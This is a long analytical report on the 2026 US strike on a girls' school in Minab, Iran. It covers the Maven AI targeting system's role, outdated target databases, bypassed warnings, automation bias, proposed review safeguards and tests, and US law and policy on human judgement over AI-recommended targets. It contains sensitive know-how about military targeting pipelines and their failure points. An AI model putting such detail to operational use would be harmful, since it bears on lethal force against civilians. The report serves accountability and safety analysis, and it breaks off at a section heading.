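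A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars had earlier named 157 victims, also including 123 children, and put the full toll at 157 to 168. If the mission relied on Airwars' list, its count does not independently confirm Airwars' figure.

Most other death counts differ only slightly. Shalev (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156 in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. AP reports that Iranian state media settled on 168 dead, but Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that state media claimed 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The publisher's note to *The Children of Minab* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives 168 dead, including 110 students. The UN mission's larger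 figure of at least 178 also covers a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

The missiles almost certainly hit where they were aimed. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used accurate guided weapons and that no fault had sent them off course. TribLive reported that four buildings on the neighbouring base were in ruins and two more had holes in the centre of their roofs. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm and a critic of the Trump administration, examined the satellite images and thought the most likely explanation was a "target misidentification".

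The evidence that the missiles were American is also strong. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Shalev notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump has said he does not think the United States did it.

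### From a naval site to an approved target

Most accounts of how the school became a target rely on unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation of the databases. Cohen's sources described the warnings that commanders received. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing people involved in the internal review. EconoTimes summarises Bloomberg's account, as does *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

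| Stage | What reportedly happened | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Walls, separate entrances and a playground had been visible for years | Firm, because satellite images show them |
| Analysis | In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Reported by the Los Angeles Times; an official told AP much the same |
| Database | The record still described an IRGC facility | Consistent across the accounts |
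| Warnings | Commanders bypassed alerts that the intelligence was out of date | Unnamed sources, through CNN |
| Recommendation | Maven listed the site among those to attack on the first day | People involved in the review, through Bloomberg |
| Target vetting | Intelligence agencies may or may not have checked the target | Unknown |
| Civilian-harm review | Specialists did not assess the site | People involved in the review, through Bloomberg |
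| Decision | A person approved the strike | Not in dispute, but the Pentagon has named nobody |

Public information was enough to recognise the bombed Iranian girls' school as a school. It had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, and it also appeared in Iranian business listings.

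Old imagery cannot be the whole explanation either. The pictures in use were reportedly seven years old, but according to AP the building became a school more than ten years before the strike. If both figures are right, even the old pictures showed a school, and the identification attached to them was out of date.

The Decoder reports that the 2019 analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool, and that at least two such tools have never been connected to MIDB, the authoritative target database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record. An official told AP that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

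The analyst had already recognised the building correctly but had no way to get that finding into the target file. A vision model that recognised the building in 2026 would have needed one too, so better image recognition, often suggested as a remedy, would not have been enough on its own to prevent the strike.

### The warnings and the reviews

According to Cohen, senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the software staff used to develop the targets.

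If many Iranian targets carried the same alert, it could not single out the school, but it was still a reason to recheck every target that carried it. The work would have been manageable. If all of the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day had needed a fresh image and half an hour of an analyst's time, the checks would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. Many of the sites had been on file for years, so most of the checking could have happened before the war. However, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the weeks before the attack.

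Target vetting, the optional check on the intelligence behind a target, could also have caught the mistake. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether the command asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Vetting might still have missed the error, because reviewers who consult the same uncorrected record tend to make the same mistake, and earlier reviews of this building had not corrected it.

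Specialists in civilian harm might have checked other evidence, such as maps, school listings and signs of daily life around the site. In late 2022, Congress directed the Pentagon to create an office for this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it sharply after taking charge. Bryant, who had run its assessments of civilian harm, told AP that the cuts ended its work updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Bloomberg's sources said the specialists never assessed the Minab site, which Bloomberg linked to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

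Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told AP that the bombing followed naturally from these cuts and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. This is only partly convincing, because the record had been wrong for years before Hegseth arrived, and Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. The cuts did not cause the error, but they removed people who might have found it. It is unclear whether a fully staffed office would have checked this one building in Minab before the war.

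### People, old data or trust in Maven

Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a March article for Semafor, that the many critics who blamed AI in the first weeks after the strike were wrong. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign told Semafor that the IRGC compound would have been a deliberate target from a list that the United States had built up over decades. They said military lawyers would have examined the list, and reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

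On this account, analysts overlooked the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti said AI would be unlikely to make this error, since software can compare old and new images or search the internet for a school at that location. According to the article, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, but this is hard to reconcile with CNN's later report of explicit warnings.

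Bloomberg's September investigation describes a larger role for the software. Its sources said that Maven included the site in its recommendations for the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

Both accounts can be true, because people could have left the record wrong and Maven could then have selected the compound from that record and recommended it. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence, because the review had interviewed those who took part. But their claim about excessive trust is a judgement about other people's reasoning. Officials under investigation may also find it convenient to blame a computer, as people with a stake in Maven may to blame the officials. Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed the project, told the Los Angeles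 Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But in Albergotti's article, he also warned of "short-circuiting critical human review" by relying on machines.

To show automation bias, an investigator would have to establish that staff checked the site less carefully because Maven had recommended it. If they would have accepted the same entry from a printed list, their mistake was to trust the database, and the software only delivered the entry faster. The system's records, which are not public, might settle this. They could show who opened the target file, for how long, whether that person looked at a recent image, and whether targets that people nominated by hand got more attention.

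No published account reports that computer vision misread the site. Albergotti writes that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but that it was unclear whether anyone had. Maven combines many kinds of data, so it could have recommended the compound based on the old record without a vision model examining the building. A model that did examine it might have correctly labelled it "building". The mistake was about whose building it was and what people used it for.

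David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike the school, according to EconoTimes. Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing human decisions. If they are right, the strike was the kind of case in which a human decision-maker is supposed to be the safeguard.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer most of these questions. WYSU (2026) reported in March that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. According to Cohen, a general from outside CENTCOM submitted the findings in April. CENTCOM then kept them, and a US official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

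CENTCOM also skipped the last part of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that commanders almost always order this review after a noteworthy strike, but that nobody had ordered it by early July. The US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Only a handful of officers could read what the interviews had revealed, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from it.

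In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials would hold back the Minab school report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that it had been nearly finished for months. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth to name a publication date by 26 October. The report had still not appeared by early December. CENTCOM has nevertheless tightened its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

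The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer.

### A correct detection in Barisha

The software may have repeated an old mistake at Minab. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's vision system reportedly performed its task correctly. It found a vehicle that people had missed while most US surveillance was pointed at the Islamic State leader's compound. The software's role became public only in 2026.

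Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, survived the attack that followed. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press and bought coffee on the road, and that his friends were taking him home. Shabibi places them about 300 metres from the raid. The helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

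All sides agree that there was a vehicle but dispute whether the men inside were a threat. A detector is as likely to report "vehicle" for three farm labourers as for three fighters, so its report was no evidence either way. The commander presumably had other grounds for concern, since the vehicle was moving at night close to a raid on one of the most wanted men in the world, but people also use village roads to get home.

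The detection still changed the outcome, because without it the three men might well have driven past unseen. A wider search brings more real threats to a commander's attention, but also more bystanders, who may then have only seconds to appear harmless. Testing how well Maven finds vehicles would not reveal this risk, since Barisha would count as a successful detection.

CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets of US strikes in Iraq in February 2024. According to Airwars, the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom the group identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not show that a model mislabelled anything, because a strike on a correctly identified target can also hit a bystander.

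### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Individual cases cannot show whether Maven makes a campaign more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia, where the software arrived at Baledogle air base in December 2017. The American campaign there got less scrutiny than the larger wars. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

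In the version of the investigation published by The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) concluded that civilian deaths rose when the U.S. military implemented AI. Shabibi also found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The timing makes a rise in deaths hard to attribute to the software. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era rule requiring commanders to be nearly certain that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* also reproduces a count of at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times the previous year's number.

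Either change could raise the number of deaths even if software played no part. Suppose a force carries out ten strikes a year and kills two civilians. If it carries out 35 strikes the next year and the risk per strike stays the same, it will kill seven. A looser rule would probably raise the risk per strike as well, since commanders could approve attacks they would previously have called off.

A fair test would compare deaths per strike with and without Maven, in similar attacks under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the military keeps secret which strikes the software supported. It is also unclear which way a rougher comparison would be biased. Commanders may have used Maven mostly on difficult targets, which would make it look worse than it was, or mostly where they already had plenty of drone video, which would make it look better.

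The death counts themselves are also disputed.

| US actions in Somalia since 2007 | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars' estimate | 91 to 167 |
| Deaths confirmed by US forces | 5 |

These totals come from Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, and even the lower estimate is 18 times the official figure. US Africa Command once claimed that it had killed 800 terrorists and no civilians in 110 strikes. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA told The Intercept (2019) that this was "just not plausible". Looser rules may widen the gap between the official figure and outside estimates, because the military may then record more dead civilians as combatants.

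Airwars' figures can also be wrong. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so a count that includes suspected American strikes can include another force's strikes.

Shabibi's analysis is therefore a good rebuttal to the claim that Maven demonstrably spared civilians in Somalia, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven killed them. The software's reported false detections there could plausibly have caused harm, but only if people acted on them. Weak intelligence on the ground would have made such errors harder to catch. *Death From Above*, in The Nation, quotes a senior Somali security official as saying that there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes".

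### The Kabul strike of 2021

People can misidentify a target even when no software misleads them. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US-based aid organisation.

The drone crews had followed the car for about eight hours, believing that Islamic State was preparing another attack. They saw Ahmadi stop at a building they associated with the group, and they saw men load containers that they took for explosives but that most likely held water. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief.

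Watching for longer can make a crew more confident in a wrong identification, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose the odds that the driver is a bomber rather than an aid worker start at 1 to 100. Both are equally likely to stop at a building or load a container, so seeing the driver do either should leave the odds unchanged. If the crew treats each such sighting as twice as likely for a bomber, ten sightings multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability from 1 to 91 percent.

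The tracker made much the same mistake when it counted the crane's boom again in every image. A person who watches for eight hours in the wrong frame of mind can reach the same false certainty, and will probably be able to give reasons for it.

A vision model might have helped someone notice a child in the Kabul video, but it would not have corrected the main error, because the crew already knew that it was looking at a car, men and containers. Said found that the video showed the child near the car about two minutes before the launch, although a viewer would have had to look closely. Maven can pick out such a figure faster than an analyst, as it did with the shepherd. But a box around the child would have helped only if someone had noticed it in time and had the authority to stop the strike.

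Compared with the Kabul strike, machines most clearly add scale. Watching one car by drone for eight hours is slow and expensive, which limits how many such mistakes a force can make. In Iran, US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. Airwars found that the opening days of the campaign covered more sites than the start of other recent US or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza, AP reports.

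Suppose one target record in 500 is as wrong as the one for Minab. A force that strikes ten targets a day would hit such a site about once every 50 days. At 340 a day, the average pace that officials gave for the first 38 days in Iran, it would hit one about every day and a half. Even if software halved the share of wrong records at the faster pace, the force would still make 17 times as many of these strikes as at the slower pace.

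Investigations do not speed up as targeting does. AP notes that the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month. At 340 targets a day, a month adds about 10,000 targets, any of which could come from the same uncorrected database.

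## What makes errors easier to catch, and what the rules require

A force that strikes hundreds of targets a day has to catch its errors before it strikes, because investigations take months. Keeping the software's label from influencing reviewers too early, or giving them new evidence, is better than telling them to be stricter, which would also lead them to reject more real launchers. Researchers have rarely tested such remedies in military targeting, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and airport security.

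### Recording a judgement before seeing the label

A reviewer who sees the vision system's label "launcher" before examining a vehicle may look mainly for features that fit the label. Hiding the label until the reviewer has recorded a judgement can reduce this form of automation bias.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two similar ones with 199 online volunteers. The volunteers chose ingredients to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these groups accepted wrong advice less often than volunteers who immediately saw the advice with an explanation, but still accepted some. The volunteers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater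 for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a tired or impatient reviewer may gain less.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a different drawback among professionals. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

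Giving an early answer makes reviewers more independent, as it may have done for the West Point cadets, but it can also make them stubborn. The procedure is most useful if a disagreement triggers a further check, since the reviewer's first answer may be wrong.

Hiding the label is also difficult, because reviewers who receive only the 145 vehicles that the software labelled as launchers can infer the label. The unit could mix in another 145 vehicles that scored just below the detector's threshold. That would conceal the labels fairly well, and at the rates in the earlier example, the added vehicles would include about one of the five missed launchers. At 72 seconds per vehicle, however, the review would take about six hours instead of three.

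### A new image from a different source

An independent reviewer can still make the same mistake as the software if both use the same old or ambiguous image. A newer image helps with outdated records, and an image from a different angle or sensor helps with lookalikes such as the crane.

US practice already includes a version of this check. Officers are expected to update and verify old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer. Yet the school in Minab reached the target list with its old identification, and commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence.

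Software could enforce the check by refusing to move a target forward until someone attaches a recent image and records what the site is now used for. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a hospital trial of a similar block, an alert that was very difficult to override when doctors ordered two drugs that are dangerous together. Doctors dropped the order in 57 percent of cases with the alert, compared with 14 percent under the usual procedure. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

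A targeting system would need an exception too, because a mobile launcher may fire or leave before another satellite passes. The software could require a named officer to give a reason for each exception, so a commander could see how often staff skip the check. Staff rarely have a good reason to skip it for a building that has been on file for years.

The reviewer also has to look for the right thing in the new image. At Minab, an analyst who had to describe the building's current use from the image alone would have been much more likely to notice the playground than one who checked only that the building was still standing.

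### Software that passes on difficult cases

Developers can design a detector to leave an object unlabeled and pass the case to a person when its confidence is low or when the image looks unlike its training data. This mainly addresses errors on unfamiliar objects.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) developed a system of this kind in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*. The system learned from past cases when an AI's result was more reliable than a clinician's. On data from British breast cancer screening, it produced 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual procedure without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66 percent. These results come from historical records, not a trial with new patients.

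The method needs many cases with a known outcome. Hospitals have these because they eventually learn which patients had cancer, but an army may never learn what a distant vehicle was. The confidence scores also have to be meaningful in the new region. Suppose a reviewer checked only the 90 labels that the launcher detector scored at 0.9 or below. The reviewer would have 38 percent less work, but 20 of the 55 labels accepted without review would be wrong.

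In targeting, using abstention to add checks is therefore safer than using it to remove them. Passing a case to a person may still not be enough, because an image that is hard for the detector may be just as hard for the reviewer. A reviewer who approves most cranes as launchers would benefit more from a radar reading or a photograph from another angle.

### Mixing known errors into the work

Airports can test screeners during ordinary shifts with threat image projection, which inserts an artificial image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener then learns that it was a test. Supervisors can measure how many of these images each screener finds, and the screener gets feedback that ordinary work rarely provides.

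The method also addresses the tendency to overlook rare targets. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when they also had short practice periods with frequent targets and feedback.

A targeting cell could mix known false launcher labels into its queue. In the earlier example, a rational reviewer caught almost none of the ten wrong labels among 1,000. If a supervisor adds 250 known false labels and the reviewer adjusts to the new mixture, the reviewer will catch about four of the ten original errors. The reviewer will also reject about 50 of the 990 real launchers and have 25 percent more labels to check.

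Test items thus make the reviewer more willing to reject a marked target, but no better at telling real launchers from false ones. They are worthwhile if a wrong strike is much worse than a delay in striking a launcher, particularly if a rejected target gets a second check instead of being dropped. To help the reviewer catch launchers the machine missed, the supervisor would also have to plant images with unmarked launchers.

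The planted errors need to resemble the software's real ones. Reviewers who practise on obvious mistakes, such as clouds labelled as buses, may learn little about catching real errors, such as those involving cranes. The software must also remove every test item before the list leaves the review screen, since a planted target that reached a strike planner could cause a wrongful strike.

### Training on failures

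General warnings about automation bias have had mixed results. In Skitka and colleagues' simulated flights, such training reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed. It did not help them notice events when the aid gave no alert, and a warning to doubt the machine's advice gives people no reason to look for such events.

Seeing an aid fail may change behaviour more directly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the underlying data before following its advice. Because the experiment was small, it is weaker evidence about whether they also made fewer mistakes.

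Patriot crews had not practised recognising false alarms before the Tornado shootdown. Better training would show them which friendly aircraft the computer tends to mistake for missiles. Reviewers checking launcher labels could study cranes that the detector has mislabelled in that region and learn to tell them from launchers. This improves sensitivity as well as caution, so reviewers can catch more errors without rejecting more real launchers. But instructors must keep collecting new examples, because the software's errors change after each update.

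*AI Decision Support Systems*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends training commanders and technical staff as well as operators. It also warns that repeated reliance on AI recommendations may erode people's ability to assess a target without them. Regular practice without the software could help prevent this, but it takes time away from the work the software was supposed to speed up.

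### Using AI to check the intelligence

After Minab, US Central Command turned to more AI as a remedy. A September article in The Yeshiva World, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building's use is military or civilian. The command also added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

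A good argument for these checks is that a program can examine every target on a list of 1,000, including the ones that look routine, whereas analysts had normally requested a computer comparison only after noticing something odd. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts had already proposed an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing the anomalies.

Such a checker also differs from a second vision model looking at the same image, which would tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Maps, school listings and military records can all be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

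In an invented example of how much work a checker could save, two of 1,000 target records are wrong, and the checker flags 80 percent of the wrong records and 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Correct records | Wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 50 | 1.6 |
| Not flagged | about 948 | 0.4 |

At half an hour per flag, analysts could investigate all the flags in 26 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. If they resolved every flag correctly, the expected number of wrong records would fall from two to 0.4.

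But only about 3 percent of the flagged records would be wrong. After dismissing 30 false warnings, an analyst may well dismiss the next one too. Commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed warnings that their data was old. The checker may also make the other 948 targets look better verified than they are. If staff had been checking some of them by hand and now stop, part of the benefit is lost.

Public sources can also be incomplete or wrong. A village school may have no website, and an enemy could list a military building as a clinic. The checker would have to treat a civilian listing as a reason to look again, not as proof of civilian use.

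The changes also leave the underlying fault in place, because Maven cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. An analyst may remove a school from one target list while the record stays wrong for every other user. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear errors of this kind. The public account includes no figures on how many errors the new checks have caught or how many false warnings they produce. The checks are probably an improvement, especially for fixed buildings, but a reliable way to correct the database would be at least as valuable.

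### What a test should measure

A developer can test a detector by comparing its labels with known answers. That test doesn't show what happens when a hurried analyst, a supervisor and a commander use the labels together. A test of the whole targeting cell has to include errors, and the testers have to know where those errors are.

| What to measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The share of wrong labels that end in an approval | How many errors get past all the reviewers together |
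| The share of real targets that reviewers reject | Whether the cell catches errors only by rejecting nearly everything |
| The share of missed targets that people find | Whether anyone still searches where the software has marked nothing |
| Time spent and evidence opened for each target | Whether people examine the evidence before approving |

Testers should compare people alone, the software alone and the two together on similar cases. Participants should use the real display at the expected pace while handling radio calls and other tasks. The images should come from a region that the developers did not use for training. The second reviewer should see what they normally would, including the first approval, because otherwise the test will miss errors that reviewers share.

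Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so a test with many more errors than daily use would make the review look far better than it is.

A test with a realistic share of errors has to be large. If a cell caught eight of the ten errors in 1,000 labels, its measured detection rate would be 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 44 to 97 percent. With 200 errors and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 74 to 85 percent. At one error per 100 labels, a test with that many errors would take 20,000 labels, or 400 hours of review at 72 seconds each. Planting a few known errors in ordinary work over several months, as airports do, is a more practical way to collect enough cases.

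If a cell approved 300 targets in a test without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At 340 strikes a day, that would mean about three wrong targets a day.

The public results for Maven fall well short of such a test. The 2024 accuracy figures don't cover software and analysts working together, and the published results of the Scarlet Dragon exercises include no count of wrong approvals. CSIS writes that Maven makes it "quick and straightforward" for analysts to validate AI labels, but a quick validation may miss an error. NGA has accredited some of the vision models, but accrediting a model does not test the people who use it. The military may have better results that it keeps secret.

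US capacity for independent testing shrank in 2025. Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of major weapons and other systems under realistic conditions. MIT Technology Review reported in *The Pentagon Is Gutting the Team That Tests AI and Weapons Systems* (2025) that the office's staff would fall from 94 to about 45. Developers and the armed services also run their own tests, but they have more reason than the office to want a system to pass.

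Congress and the White House have since asked for common standards. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standardised assessment framework for the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Rosen and Anderson-Samways urge the Pentagon to fund more testing before that framework is ready. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also orders standard methods for testing high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In December, the House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) included a section on a shared test repository and regional test hubs. These measures could rebuild some capacity, but a framework that assesses only models would not test the human check.

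### The legal duty to verify a target

International law requires more than a person's approval of a target. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or civilian object. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

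The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual*, which now directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A battery crew that may have a minute before a missile hits can check less than a planner with a month. For most fixed buildings, it is clearly feasible to check a recent image and search public records. The duty can also become more demanding as technology improves. If Maven can compare a target with new imagery in minutes, a commander will find it harder to argue that there was no time to check.

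Article 57 does not set a minimum time per target or a required number of reviewers, and it does not mention AI. A commander may use software to help verify a target, but relying on its output must be reasonable given what the commander knows or could find out. A commander who has heard that the detector fails in snow, or that the database is years out of date, has more reason to seek other evidence.

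It can be difficult to hold someone responsible when the error is in a database. In 1999, for example, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the international war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must have an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. But it advised against holding the aircrew responsible, or the senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency.

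If investigators treated Minab in the same way, each person might be able to point to a record that someone else should have corrected. The reported alerts weaken that defence for anyone who knew about them.

Target vetting is optional under US doctrine, which therefore offers less protection than the legal duty might suggest. The commander must still verify the target in some way, but may decide that existing intelligence is enough. Requiring vetting for schools, hospitals and similar sites would not help when the record does not identify them as such. Requiring it for every target with an old record or a conflicting source would have been more likely to cover the Minab school.

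### Directive 3000.09 and the tools it leaves out

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, a weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

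Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank possible actions. They write that officials have given these systems little scrutiny, assuming that a person who makes the final decision preserves human judgement, but the software has already shaped the choice by then.

The gap is only partial, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers weapons that identify possible targets, cue them to an operator or rank them. The directive may therefore cover a function when it is part of a missile system but not when it runs on a separate planning platform such as Maven. That distinction makes little sense if the aim is to prevent misidentification, since an error on the planning platform can affect many weapons. Decision-support software must still comply with the law of war and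 the Pentagon's other policies on AI.

The memo proposes extending the directive and making one named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. That person will probably be more careful if they expect to answer for a mistake, but accountability alone gives them no new evidence, so they may simply reject more real targets.

Another proposal would have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. If there were 1,000 targets a day and each needed 15 minutes at each of four stages, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day. That would fill an eight-hour shift for 125 people, about six times as many as in the Scarlet Dragon cell. A military that has saved thousands of analysts' hours could staff the reviews, but they would use up much of the time saved. The memo also calls for logs and readable records of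 the AI's reasoning, which would let investigators see what information led to a recommendation.

Congress began to act on the gap in 2026. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 1513 of the committee's bill, which would require new policy for AI systems that support or "materially influence" decisions to use force. The provision covers operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In that article, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute notes that ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. AI may consider the same factors, but its reasons are much harder to inspect.

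Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but fears that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. That risk is greater for a rule that bans a particular use than for one that requires regular tests, because a better system can pass the tests.

The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reports. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes parallel work in the Senate. The House and Senate texts still differed in December, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), so none of these provisions had yet become law.

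In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump ordered a separate revision, giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requiring it to review the directive every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. CSIS argues for treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring platforms like Maven under weapons policy, but Just Security argues that the existing definitions need only an update.

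A revised directive could also weaken the human check. The memorandum is meant to "responsibly accelerate" the military's use of AI. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association writes that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

International commitments are weaker still. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration covers decision-support systems because it applies to military AI in general. However, it is not legally binding and does not set a test of whether the training works.

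UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also covered automation bias among operators. But the talks are about autonomous weapons, so an agreement could leave out software that recommends targets to a person. A country could then follow the new rules while its officers spent only a few seconds approving each target on a list.

### Whether approval protects civilians

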